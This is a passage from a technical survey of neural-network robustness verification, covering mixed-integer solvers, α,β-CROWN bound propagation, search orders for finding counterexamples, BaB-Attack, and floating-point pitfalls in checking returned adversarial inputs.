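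Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the view that gradient attacks are close to optimal. They also found many cases where the smallest adversarial change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. In the worst of these, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest counterexample and ended in a worse local minimum. Starting with random steps helped little, but starting with a small step towards the known optimum let the attack find it. If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it tended to do badly on that image for others.

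An attack that averages 12% from the optimum can still miss a large share of the images whose smallest adversarial change falls just under a fixed limit, which is where Tjeng and colleagues saw PGD fail. On a second network that Carlini and colleagues tested, the nearest counterexample was at 0.193 on average and the attack's was at 0.211. For an image with those distances, the attack would find nothing under a limit of 0.2, though the network is still vulnerable.

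The second network had gone through adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from attacked inputs. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so the defence had moved the counterexamples further away and not just defeated the attack used in training. The changes found by the attack were also larger than the smallest possible ones by about the same percentage on both networks. That gap would have been wider on the defended network if training had merely made counterexamples harder to find using gradients. However, in seven of the 35 cases the defended network had a closer counterexample than the original, by 12.8% on average. The defended network was also easier to analyse, with 81 searches finishing instead of 38, and Carlini and colleagues could not explain why. Ten images and fewer than a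 hundred neurons provide too little evidence to conclude much about larger networks.

Later comparisons on small networks also found that attacks come close to the smallest change on average but miss it by more on some images. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, compared attacks with the mixed-integer optimum on 50 digit images, using straight-line distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack's changes were 3% larger than necessary on average for one network and 7% for the other, but about 45% larger in the worst case for each. Their own attack matched the optimum on all 50 images for both networks. It picks random points near the image, works out which ReLUs are active at each, and solves the much easier problem that remains once those states are fixed. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, took the best result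 from seven attacks for each image, which overestimated the true distance by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average on small digit and photograph classifiers. The error was regular enough to predict the true distance from the one the attacks found, and they suggest using such predictions to help certify robustness. The predictions are estimates, not proofs, and could be calibrated only on networks small enough to solve exactly.

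### What exact optimisation handles now

The experiments above are old, and the figure of 100,000 ReLUs in particular needs careful interpretation, because a network's training affects how hard it is to verify. In 2025, Liao and colleagues tested a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs that had not been trained to be easy to verify. They encoded every unstable ReLU exactly and allowed 10,000 seconds per image, with a permitted change of 0.026. The solver proved 40% of the images robust, taking 6,100 seconds on average. Another 10% were misclassified or successfully attacked, and half stayed undecided. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2023 competition, also proved 40%, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. It needed about two seconds per image for a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, the same number as in Tjeng and colleagues' largest network, because special training had made it easy to verify.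 That training also reduced the network's accuracy to 29%.

*FocusBranch* (2026) reports similar results for attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount. Gurobi with an exact encoding verified some fully connected networks when three to six pixels could change, but no convolutional instances.

Current verifiers therefore use mixed-integer solvers selectively. One approach computes accurate bounds for the first layers with an exact encoding and then switches to faster methods, but Liao and colleagues say this works only up to about 2,000 ReLUs. Their own verifier runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then gives 0/1 variables to a few of the most important ReLUs and relaxes the rest. It scales to around 20,000 neurons and leaves 8–15% of images undecided on the hard networks they tried, compared with 20–58% for α,β-CROWN alone. The gain is in proving robustness, since a solution that violates the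 property may be spurious when some ReLUs are relaxed. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes that any solution of the exact program is a genuine adversarial example, but recommends solving that program only for small networks.

The 2026 competition entries follow the same pattern. Ladner and colleagues' report describes α,β-CROWN as using a mixed-integer formulation "for smaller networks", with tight bounds that it computes itself. Vibecheck, which came second, includes a mixed-integer solver among other techniques, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass individual cases to such a solver during its search. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closest to using the solver to generate counterexamples. Its verifier, BaVerLy, processes several images together for speed, and when one of them appears not to be robust, it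 checks that image with a separate mixed-integer program.

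## Branch and bound with bound propagation: α,β-CROWN

A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into cases and solves a linear program for each one. The tools that now lead the competition also split the problem, but they replace the linear program with bound propagation, which passes linear inequalities through the network layer by layer. This takes less computation and runs well on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, bounds the margin with the bound propagation method CROWN, tightens the bound by adjusting slopes (α), splits ReLUs and builds the resulting constraints into the bound (β), and can add cutting planes. For smaller networks it can also call a mixed-integer solver.

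Like a mixed-integer solver, α,β-CROWN keeps a lower bound on the margin in each case and an upper bound equal to the lowest margin of any input tried so far. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the lower bounds usually come from bound calculations and the upper bounds from adversarial attacks.

Bound calculations can supply inputs as well. Each bound is lowest at some permitted input, and running the network there costs a single prediction.

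### Attacking before proving

By default, α,β-CROWN runs a PGD attack before it computes any bounds, because a successful attack makes the rest of the work unnecessary. SuperSimple, which uses the same library for its bounds, also attacks first. Agate, an early-stage tool that entered the 2026 competition, instead runs a simple attack and a basic proof method in parallel.

An attack runs the network at every step, so it confirms its own candidates. When it fails, the verifier moves on to the bounds.

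### Linear bounds and the inputs they suggest

For each unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps the upper line of the triangle relaxation but replaces its two lower edges with a single lower line through zero. The ReLU's input b and output f then satisfy

αb ≤ f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1, where l and u again bound b. One CROWN bound is therefore looser than the full triangle.

To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. Wherever a ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, CROWN substitutes the lower line, and wherever the coefficient is negative it substitutes the upper line. Each substitution can only lower the expression, so the result stays below the true margin. After the last layer, only the network's inputs remain:

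m(x) ≥ a·x + c for every permitted x

The same procedure gives l and u for each ReLU, with the ReLU's input in place of the margin.

Minimising a linear function over a box is easy. If the box has centre x₀ and radius δ, the lowest point has coordinates

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ − δ · sign(aᵢ)

This is the PGD update with one full-length step, but with the slope of the bound in place of the network's gradient. The gradient describes the margin near one input, while the slope comes from a bound that holds over the whole permitted set.

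The one-input example network, m(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5), shows the difference. The upper line for its ReLU is f ≤ 0.25x + 0.25. The ReLU's coefficient is −4, so CROWN substitutes this line and gets

m(x) ≥ 1 + 0.5x − (x + 1) = −0.5x

The bound is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5, the same answer the mixed-integer relaxation gave. Running the network there also gives −0.5, so the candidate is a true counterexample and the verifier doesn't need to split. PGD moves left from x = 0 because it follows the local slope, but the bound decreases to the right.

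Interval arithmetic takes only as much computation as two to four ordinary runs of the network, according to De Palma and colleagues, but it would not have produced this candidate. In the example, it combines the lowest value of 0.5x, at x = −1, with the highest ReLU output, at x = 1, to get a bound of −1.5. No single input gives both values, so the bound is looser and does not correspond to any input.

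### Optimising the slopes

The slope α of the lower line matters only for ReLUs with positive coefficients, and the example network has none. Consider instead

h(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x + ReLU(x)

with x between −1 and 1. This equals 0.3 + 0.5|x|, so its smallest value is 0.3 and the property holds. Substituting the lower line gives h(x) ≥ 0.3 + (α − 0.5)x. With α = 0 the bound is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.2, and with α = 1 it is lowest at x = −1, with the same value. The network outputs 0.8 at both inputs, so both candidates are spurious. With α = 0.5 the x term disappears and the bound is 0.3, which proves the property.

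CROWN fixes each slope, usually at 0 or 1, whichever leaves less space between the two lines. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. In the example, the bound rises as α increases from 0 or decreases from 1, so both starting points lead to 0.5. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on the hidden layers together with the bound on the output.

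Changing the slopes can also produce a counterexample, because it can change the input that minimises the bound. Checking each new candidate takes one more run of the network.

SuperSimple stops at this stage. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison understates what its simple method can do, but the later stages clearly contribute more proofs than counterexamples.

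### A good bound with a bad candidate

A bound can be exactly right and still suggest the wrong input. Take

g(x) = 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

on [−1, 1], which equals 0.9 − |x|. The counterexamples are the inputs at or beyond 0.9 in either direction. Both ReLUs are unstable, and their upper lines are 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. These add up to 1 whatever x is, so the relaxed bound is −0.1 at every x.

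The true minimum of g is also −0.1, so no tighter bound exists. But the bound is constant, so every permitted input minimises it. A solver may propose x = 0, where the network outputs 0.9. This candidate is spurious even though the property is false, so a spurious candidate does not indicate what the final verdict will be.

Splitting at zero resolves this. When x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so g(x) = 0.9 − x, which is lowest at x = 1. When x ≤ 0, g is lowest at x = −1. The network outputs −0.1 at both inputs, so both are true counterexamples.

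On this network, PGD moves outward and reaches the violation from any starting point other than exactly zero. On the earlier example network, it fails from three quarters of the starting points, while the relaxation finds the answer immediately. Neither method is always better, and trying both takes little compute.

### Splitting and the β constraints

When the bound is still negative and no candidate has turned out to be a counterexample, the verifier splits on an unstable ReLU, which removes the slack introduced by relaxing that ReLU.

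The active case also requires b ≥ 0, and the inactive case requires b ≤ 0. The box formula for the lowest point ignores these constraints and minimises over all permitted inputs, including those outside the case. Suppose the verifier splits h(x) = 0.3 − 0.5x + ReLU(x) before it has optimised the slopes. In the active case, h(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, and its lowest value over the whole box is −0.2, at x = −1. That input violates x ≥ 0, but the negative bound still prevents the verifier from closing the case.

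β-CROWN corrects this by subtracting βb from the bound in the active case, with β ≥ 0. Since b cannot be negative in that case, the result is still a valid lower bound. Here it becomes 0.3 + (0.5 − β)x, and β = 0.5 raises the minimum to 0.3, which closes the case. In the inactive case the verifier adds βb instead. It adjusts the β values by gradient ascent along with the slopes, so it never has to solve a linear program for the case, and it can process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

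A candidate found while searching one case may lie outside that case and still be a counterexample, because any permitted input that breaks the property counts as one.

Testing only the corners of the input range can miss counterexamples inside it. If the constant in h is −0.1 instead of 0.3, the counterexamples are the inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, in the middle of the range. With α = 0 or 1, minimising the relaxation gives x = 1 or x = −1, where the network outputs 0.4. With the best slope, or the best β after a split, the bound is flat at −0.1, so every input minimises it. A verifier that tries only corners would miss the violation even after splitting every ReLU. At that point each case is a linear program, and a solver can return its minimiser, x = 0. PGD would find the region from any starting point, since the margin slopes down towards the middle from both sides.

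The choice of which ReLU to split strongly affects running time. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, compared three rules on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, excluding misclassified ones. FSB, the leading rule at the time, estimates the effect of each split and then computes actual bounds for the most promising ones. Their own rule, UPB, reuses numbers from the bound just computed. It scores each ReLU by multiplying the height of its upper line at b = 0 by the line's weight in the bound, because a split removes exactly this term. In the first example network, the height is 0.375 and the weight is 4, so the score is 1.5.

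On a network trained for changes of 2/255, UPB took 113 seconds per image on average, FSB took 128 and SR, an older rule, took 216. The timeout rates were 5.7%, 6.2% and 11.7%, respectively. UPB examined about 930 cases per image, counting only the images that both it and FSB finished, and SR examined over 5,000. At 8/255, the average times were closer, at 237, 243 and 304 seconds. These rules are designed to close cases quickly, while some later search orders are designed to reach violations first.

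### Cutting planes and the exact solver

Some relaxations are loose because they treat each ReLU separately. Take two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and the margin

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Each ReLU input runs from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Together they give the bound m ≥ 0.5 − x₁, which reaches its minimum of −0.5 at x₁ = 1. The network's actual margin there is 0.5 for every x₂, so the candidate counterexample is spurious. The bound is too low because the upper lines overestimate the ReLU outputs.

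A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for every actual behaviour of the network and excludes some behaviours that only the relaxation allows. In this example, the sum of the two ReLU outputs is at most x₁ + 1. Adding this inequality gives m ≥ 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5, which proves the property without a split. GCP-CROWN uses such inequalities in bound propagation. BICCOS, a later method, derives them from cases that the search has already verified.

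Cutting planes help find counterexamples only indirectly, by removing false behaviours so that the next candidate is more likely to be real. Some false behaviours cannot be removed this way. In the network g, the spurious point x = 0 with both ReLUs at 0.5 is the average of the true behaviours at x = 1 and x = −1. Any linear inequality that holds for both also holds for their average, so no valid cut can remove the point and the verifier has to split.

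When α,β-CROWN passes a smaller network to a mixed-integer solver, it uses α-CROWN to compute the ReLU bounds in the encoding. Any solution that violates the property is then a counterexample, apart from rounding error.

### What stays undecided

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark for the 2026 competition, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, using 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He had trained the classifiers with MTL-IBP (De Palma et al., 2023), which adds the loss on attacked inputs to a loss based on interval bounds. The last column of the table gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN neither proved robust nor timed out on. It should have found a counterexample for each of these images.

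| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct without change | Proved robust | Timed out | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
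| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or about 5%. The worst case was the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where the undecided images outnumber those with a counterexample.

### The same step in other verifiers

Verifiers that share α,β-CROWN's bounds can differ in how they search for counterexamples. The verifier in De Palma and colleagues' 2022 paper builds on OVAL, an earlier branch-and-bound framework, and uses β-CROWN for its lower bounds. It searches for counterexamples with MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that moves in the direction of a running sum of gradients, in which older gradients count less. This momentum can carry the attack past a small dip in the margin. De Palma and colleagues ran the attack repeatedly on each property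 with different settings, within a limit of 1,800 seconds, and gave up early on properties that seemed likely to time out.

On average, their networks trained for 2/255 withstood this attack on 66.4% of test images, and the verifier proved 62.0% robust. That left roughly one image in 23 with neither a counterexample nor a proof. Their training method penalises loose relaxations, but one version drops the penalty for any image on which the training attack succeeds, because they considered tight bounds useless where the property is false. This raised accuracy under attack from 31.9% to 32.8% at 8/255 and made no clear difference at 2/255.

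A verifier can also run attacks during the search. For example, verivital's *nnenum*, which represents each layer's reachable values as geometric sets and splits on ReLUs, can run several attacks from a standard library while it searches its tree of cases.

NeuralSAT adds clause learning, the technique that made satisfiability solvers fast. Suppose the search shows that no counterexample has ReLU 1 active and ReLU 7 inactive. NeuralSAT records this as a rule, and whenever it later makes ReLU 1 active, it sets ReLU 7 to active without computing any bounds. One failed case can rule out many others elsewhere in the tree. The rules never produce a counterexample, but on a SAT problem they leave fewer empty cases to search. BICCOS applies much the same idea using cutting planes. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who developed NeuralSAT, report that it placed fourth in its first competition, in 2023, and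 second in 2024. Its entry in the 2026 report emphasises that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score on the regular track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Most of its parts are familiar, including bound propagation, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN, geometric sets like those in nnenum, and a mixed-integer solver, which can return counterexamples directly. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that the developers call "maybe new". Bak and Wehbe were also on the nnenum team, whose verifier finished eleventh on a machine without a graphics processor. On the regular track, Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum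 and none for Vibecheck.

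## Branch and bound tuned to find violations

A branch-and-bound verifier has to choose which open case to bound next. As *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes it, the search ends when the lowest bound across all cases rises above zero or when one case yields a violation. A proof has to close every case, so the order of the cases doesn't affect the total work, but it does determine how soon the verifier reaches a violation if there is one.

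### Why the order matters for SAT

Suppose a verifier repeatedly splits a problem in two, ten levels deep, giving 2,047 cases, and only one of the 1,024 cases on the bottom level yields a real counterexample. If the verifier works level by level, it bounds the 1,023 upper cases and then about half of the bottom ones, roughly 1,500 in total. If it always follows the branch that leads to the counterexample, it bounds the original problem and two cases on each level, 21 in total. If no counterexample exists, it bounds all 2,047 cases in either order.

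The argument about proofs depends on the verifier treating a case the same way whenever it reaches it. Tools that learn rules from failed cases, such as NeuralSAT, don't do this, so the order in which they explore cases can also affect how long a proof takes.

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that verifiers typically split the case with the lowest bound first. This makes sense for a proof, since the lowest bound over the open cases is the bound for the whole problem. But it tends to produce a wide, shallow tree, and a solver's candidate counterexamples become reliable only deep in the tree, where few ReLUs are still relaxed.

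In 2021, Xingwu Guo and colleagues published eager falsification, an early method that reorders the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes it as treating each wrong label as a separate subproblem, which gives nine subproblems for a ten-class classifier. Guo and colleagues measure how similar each wrong label is to the right one and start with the most similar. For a handwritten 4, this would probably mean trying 9 before 0.

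### Scoring the cases

Two later verifiers apply the same idea to the cases inside the tree. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, and Zhang, Bandara and colleagues followed it with Oliva. Both estimate how likely each open case is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/pₘᵢₙ

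Depth is the number of ReLUs the verifier has fixed in the case, K is the total number in the network, p is the case's lower bound on the margin, and pₘᵢₙ is the lowest such bound. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A very negative bound raises the score because the case is far from being proved. Greater depth also raises it, because deeper cases have less relaxation left and their negative bounds are more likely to reflect real violations. A case with a positive bound scores minus infinity, and a confirmed counterexample scores plus infinity and ends the search.

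In practice the bound affects the score much more than the number of fixed ReLUs does. The largest network in the tests has 6,756 ReLUs, so fixing 20 of them adds only about 0.0015 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5.

Fukuda and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small network with two inputs. The original problem has a bound of −2.7, and splitting it gives two cases with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. The second case ranks higher by the score, and splitting it leads to a real counterexample. ABONN bounds five cases in all, compared with seven for a level-by-level search.

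Because the score is only an estimate, a search that always follows it can get stuck in an unproductive part of the tree. Oliva's greedy version accepts this risk. ABONN reduces it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It walks down from the top of the tree and at each split compares the two branches by

score + 0.2 · √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of cases already under the split and n the number under the branch. If one branch holds 90 cases and the other 10, the neglected branch gets a bonus about 0.13 larger, which can outweigh a moderately lower score.

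Oliva's second version uses simulated annealing, which starts out exploring almost at random and becomes greedier. At each split, it chooses a branch at random with probability exp(−difference/T) and otherwise takes the better-scoring one. Here, the difference is between the two branches' scores, and T shrinks by 1% per round. In Fukuda and colleagues' example, the scores differ by about 0.024, so Oliva would choose at random 98% of the time at the start and less than 3% of the time after 500 rounds.

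### What the new orders gained

The table gives the number of local robustness problems that each verifier settled, with either verdict, within 1,000 seconds. The breadth-first baseline uses the same bounds and splitting rule as ABONN and Oliva, so the comparison isolates the effect of search order.

| Experiment | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Scored order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
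| ABONN, digits | 216 | 154 | 139 | – | 149 |
| ABONN, photographs | 336 | 76 | 110 | – | 248 |
| Oliva, digits | 178 | 161 | 131 | 153 | 162 greedy, 152 annealing |
| Oliva, photographs | 512 | 115 | 176 | 190 | 377 greedy, 358 annealing |

The scored orders settled more than three times as many problems as breadth-first search on the photograph networks, but made little difference on the smaller digit networks. The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are less informative because both experiments ran on an eight-core CPU, and those two tools rely on a GPU for speed.

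The gains come mainly from SAT problems. For violations that the baseline also found, Oliva's greedy version had median speed-ups of about 2.5 and 3 on two photograph networks. On UNSAT problems it took about as long as the baseline, as the argument about order predicts. ABONN showed the same pattern on the digit network that Fukuda and colleagues analysed this way. But on a photograph network, ABONN was also faster on UNSAT problems, which surprised them. They suspect the new order led the splitting rule to better choices, but left the question for later work.

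Oliva's largest speed-up on a single problem was 81-fold, but its median over all problems was about 2.2-fold. Its search order can also slow verification. On one digit-recognition problem, the greedy version took about fifty times as long as the baseline. The annealing version's randomness can help in such cases, since another run explores the tree differently. On one violated problem, repeated runs of the annealing version found a counterexample, while ABONN found none even after Zhang, Bandara and colleagues let it run past the time limit.

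It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the score. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues varied λ from 0, which uses only the bound, to 1, which uses only the depth, on 25 problems. The average speed-up was 4.69 at the default of 0.5 and at least 3.39 at every setting. With λ = 0, the greedy version splits the case with the lowest bound, which is the order that Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute to existing verifiers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from abandoning breadth-first search, and a verifier that already works on the lowest bound first would gain less.

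In 2026, Ladner and colleagues list a competition entry called ACT, whose search draws on eager falsification, tree search and randomised falsification. Its team, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, also worked on both ABONN and Oliva. ACT came tenth of thirteen, although the ranking reflects the whole tool and not just its search order.

### BaB-Attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues went further and did not try to prove robustness. Their method, BaB-Attack, uses a verifier's bounds only to decide where to look for counterexamples. The method could be made complete by returning to every case it skipped, but they judged that this would take too much time and memory.

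BaB-Attack first runs a variant of PGD from many diverse starting points. It keeps a pool of near misses (inputs with small positive margins) that differ in which ReLUs are active. This pool then guides two parallel searches.

The first search is a beam search that runs on a graphics processor. It works down from the top of the tree, keeping a limited number of promising cases at each stage and dropping the rest. It fixes eight ReLUs at a time, which splits one case into 256, and bounds them all in a batch. It discards the cases with positive bounds and randomly chooses which of the others to continue with, weighting each by exp(−0.1 × bound), so a case with a bound of −10 has about 2.7 times the weight of one with a bound near zero.

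Reaching the bottom of the search tree this way would take too long, so BaB-Attack passes the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver. It also fixes the ReLUs on which the near misses agree, a shortcut known as diving. If they agree on seven of ten open ReLUs, the solver has 8 patterns to check instead of 1,024. Diving can exclude a real counterexample, which is acceptable for an attack but not for a proof.

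The second search starts from the bottom of the tree. It takes one near miss, whose activation pattern is fully known, and frees the ReLUs whose states vary most across the pool. A mixed-integer solver then looks for the lowest margin among the patterns this allows. If the result is still not a counterexample, it joins the pool. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried restarting PGD from the near misses, but this did not help because earlier attacks had already pushed those inputs as far as they could.

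### Results on the hard instances

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested eight small classifiers on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then AutoAttack. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove the remaining images robust. The hard instances were the images that were neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. BaB-Attack then ran for up to an hour on each one, as did Gurobi on the exact mixed-integer encoding.

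| Network | Permitted change | Proved robust | Earlier attacks succeeded | Hard instances | Gurobi (average time) | BaB-Attack (average time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| Digits B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| Photographs C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| Photographs D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
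| Photographs E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| Photographs F | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

The other two networks came from Tjeng and colleagues' experiments and were trained in a way that makes proofs easy. Together they had only one hard instance, so the comparison excludes them.

BaB-Attack found 88 counterexamples among the 3,200 hard instances, and Gurobi found 56. BaB-Attack was also 9 to 18 times as fast on every network except the easiest, digits A. The comparison was fairer to Gurobi than the earlier mixed-integer experiments, because Gurobi received tight bounds from α-CROWN. Both methods used eight processor cores, but BaB-Attack also had an RTX 3080 Ti graphics card. The average times leave out runs that reached the time limit, so they understate the time spent on an image when the attack fails.

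Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran six more attacks on the hard instances. Square, which changes random square patches without using gradients, did best and succeeded on seven images. A setting of AutoAttack that uses more computation succeeded on two, as did an attack that models a distribution of adversarial inputs. The other three attacks failed on every image. These attacks averaged at most about 12 seconds per image.

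A further experiment removed parts of BaB-Attack to see which ones mattered. On digits B, a beam search that chose cases at random found 4 counterexamples, and guiding it by the verifier's bounds raised this to 6. Adding diving gave 10, adding the bottom-up search instead gave 31, and using all the parts gave 32. Most of the successes on this network therefore depended on the bottom-up search, which refines the near misses of gradient attacks, and the better search order added little. On digits A, the bounds helped more, raising the count from 8 to 16 of the 20 eventually found.

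### Searching linear regions without a proof

The bottom-up search resembles the older attack by Croce and Hein, which also works with fixed ReLU states. Inputs with the same activation pattern form a linear region, and the attack searches one region at a time for the closest counterexample. Each search is a convex quadratic program for L2 distance and a linear program for L1 or L∞ distance.

The attack starts from the result of DeepFool, a fast attack, then checks the region around the original image and samples random points to choose further regions. Some of the samples are close to the best counterexample so far, and others are around counterexamples up to 1.5 times as far from the original image. Moving systematically from one region to its neighbours would be impractical, because the best point in a region usually lies where many boundaries meet, and a region can have exponentially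 many neighbours there.

In the one-input example network from the first section, the region attack finds the closest counterexample, 6/7, from any random point above 0.5. PGD succeeds from the same starting points, so the region attack has no better odds there if it samples uniformly. Its advantage is that it finds the exact solution within a region it reaches. Croce and Hein also argue that it suits networks whose defences mislead gradient attacks, because it relies on the network's geometry.

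With the paper's settings, the attack visits at most 1,531 regions per image, while even the smallest digit network, with 50 ReLUs, has up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) activation patterns. The attack therefore cannot prove that its result is the closest counterexample. In the earlier comparison, only the mixed-integer solver could confirm that the attack had matched the true minimum. The attack found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

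### Whether these methods are attacks in their own right

All 88 of BaB-Attack's successes come from images that had already survived strong attacks. AutoAttack scores zero on these images by construction, and Square and one of the other later attacks were also at a disadvantage because they are components of AutoAttack. The comparison shows that BaB-Attack can find violations that input-space attacks miss, but not how it would do on the 13,430 images on which the earlier attacks fooled the same six networks. Its successes add about 0.7% to that number, though more violations may remain among the 3,112 images still undecided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend running simpler attacks first and keeping BaB-Attack for what is left. They designed it as part of a verifier for networks that need a precise answer, and later reported building it into α,β-CROWN.

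The problems used to test ABONN and Oliva were not selected by whether an attack had failed on them. For Oliva, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues adjusted the permitted change to each image until the breadth-first baseline needed at least one split. This excludes problems that the first bound settles immediately, but it may leave in many violations that PGD would find in seconds. Both experiments support the claim that a better search order makes a verifier faster on SAT problems, but neither includes a gradient attack, so they don't show whether the verifier would beat one.

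Simple search can have the advantage on unfiltered problems. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a falsifier that samples inputs without using gradients and concentrates on promising areas. On ACAS Xu, it found every violation that the verifiers reported, usually orders of magnitude faster than nnenum. Reluplex took an average of 39 minutes to find each violation of property 2, while the falsifier found many of them in less than a tenth of a second. In the hardest published case, it needed about 70,000 samples and 19 seconds, and missed the violation in 4 of 100 runs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which suits sampling, and the paper leaves image classifiers for later work.

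## Checking that a returned input really violates the property

Running the network on a returned input is enough to confirm a violation when the margin is well below zero. But solvers often return inputs whose margin is zero or very close to it, and then the result can depend on numerical precision, the order of additions and the chip used.

### Rounding at the edge of a violation

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits. Single precision keeps 24, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps 53, or about sixteen. After each addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store.

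The one-input example network has the margin m(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5), which equals 3 − 3.5x beyond x = 0.5. Reluplex returned x = 6/7, where the margin is exactly zero. Binary floating point cannot represent 6/7 exactly. The nearest single-precision number is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ above it, and the nearest double-precision number is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ below it. The counterexamples start at 6/7 and continue to the right, so only the single-precision number is a counterexample. Running the network gives the same result. The computed margin is exactly 0 in single precision, which counts as a violation, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, which does not.

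The order of operations also matters. The single-precision result of 0 comes from adding 0.5x to 1 and then subtracting the ReLU term, which loses a small amount because 1 + 0.5x has more digits than single precision can hold. Subtracting the ReLU term from 1 first and then adding 0.5x gives about −3 × 10⁻⁸, the true margin at the stored input. Both results count as violations here, but only the second would if a violation required a margin strictly below zero.

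A large layer adds up thousands of products, and processors and software libraries group the additions differently. Two machines can therefore compute slightly different outputs from the same network and input, even when both work correctly.

Writing the returned input to a file with too few digits causes larger errors. Rounding 6/7 to three decimals gives 0.857, where the margin is 0.0005, and rounding it to five gives 0.85714, where the margin is about 0.00001. Both margins are positive, so neither input is a counterexample. At x = 1 the margin is −0.5, which ordinary rounding error could not make positive.

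Rounding can also push an input out of the permitted set. Suppose the permitted range is centred on 0.1 with a radius of 0.2, so its upper limit is 0.3. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which is slightly too large. This affects any tool that returns corners of the permitted box, as bound propagation does. The tool can avoid the problem by copying the limit from the property file or by rounding towards the centre.

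### Inputs that worked on only one machine

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that tools were supposed to supply both the input and the network's output for each counterexample. Some left out the output, and others gave one that differed from the result of ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers use to run the networks. The organisers therefore ignored all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

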